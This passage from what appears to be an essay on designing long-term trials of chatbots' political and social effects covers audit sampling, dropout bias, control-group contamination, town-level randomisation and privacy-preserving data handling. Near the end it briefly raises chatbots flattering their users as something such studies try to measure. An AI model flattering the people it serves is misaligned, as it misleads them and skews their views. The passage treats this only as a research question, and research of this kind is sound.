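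Metaxa and Engler suggest repeating each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Asking four chatbots the same 50 political questions 20 times each every week would produce 208,000 answers a year. Testing each chatbot with three kinds of account, such as one with a liberal history, one with a conservative history and one with none, would triple that. The monitoring has to start before the trial, and researchers should also save each participant's model version and memory setting. The monitoring is expensive. Some companies may also threaten legal action, so Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect researchers who audit AI systems.

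### Dropouts, other AI tools and people outside the trial

People drop out of long studies, which distorts the results most when one group loses more people than the other. In the eight-week trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey, which paid $10. In the two-week deactivation trial, the share was about 12 percentage points lower in the control group than in the group that gave up AI. If a year-long trial had the same gap, and the additional people missing from the control group were 0.5 SD less lonely than those who remained, even after allowing for their earlier answers, the control group would look about 0.07 SD lonelier than it should. That is more than two thirds of the effect on loneliness that the deactivation trial found.

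Equal payments for completing surveys would help, as would paying a random sample of dropouts generously to answer one last questionnaire. Dropout is less of a problem for measuring turnout, because researchers can look up the voting records of people who stopped answering surveys, if those people agreed to this at the start.

Keeping a control group away from AI for a year is close to impossible. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a control group with no access to the study's chatbot, but acknowledges that its members could use any other. Even people who use no chatbot may read AI summaries above their search results. Researchers therefore need to log AI use in every group and plan for a larger sample. They should also describe the result as the effect of using chatbots more, since everyone in the trial will have had some exposure to AI.

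Chatbots may also affect people who never use them. If a man asks a chatbot for advice instead of his neighbour, the neighbour's social life changes too, and a council that receives thousands of AI-written letters may stop reading letters altogether. An ordinary trial cannot detect such changes, just as it could not detect the indirect effect of Facebook's voting message.

Researchers could randomly assign whole towns rather than individuals, for example by offering free access and training through the public libraries of some towns and not others. They would then survey both users and non-users. But residents of the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional resident provides less new information. If that resemblance accounted for 1% of the variation (an illustrative figure), a trial surveying 200 people per town would need about three times as many people as one that assigns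 individuals. A town-level trial would also miss effects that reach the whole country, such as changes in how national parties campaign.

### Who would hold the data

The ideal study would combine people's private chatbot conversations, political opinions and voting records. This data would be highly sensitive because a leak could reveal details of a participant's marriage or health as well as their politics.

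AI companies already have users' conversations and can link them to survey answers. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed some users an optional 11-question pop-up survey, linked the answers to internal user identifiers, and analysed their conversations with automated methods that protected their privacy. A company could ask about voting in the same way. But many users would be reluctant to tell an AI company how they vote, and outside researchers would depend on the company's account of what it found.

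In Cheng and colleagues' study of donated histories, participants uploaded their history to a website that labelled each message, then downloaded a file containing only the labels, times and summary figures. They could inspect this file before deciding whether to give it to the researchers, who never stored the conversations. The website used Google's Gemini to label the messages, so the text still passed through another AI company. A model small enough to run on the participant's own computer would avoid that, though it might label messages less accurately.

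Dividing the data would reduce the risk further. A university could keep the survey answers, while a separate body, such as a national statistics office, matched them to usage summaries and voting records and let researchers analyse the data without taking individual records away. But nobody outside the company could read the original conversations to check the labels, so any finding on whether chatbots flatter their users would rest on software judgements that critics could not verify. Some participants could agree to let independent researchers read a random sample of their messages, but people with something to hide would probably refuse, so the sample might not be representative.
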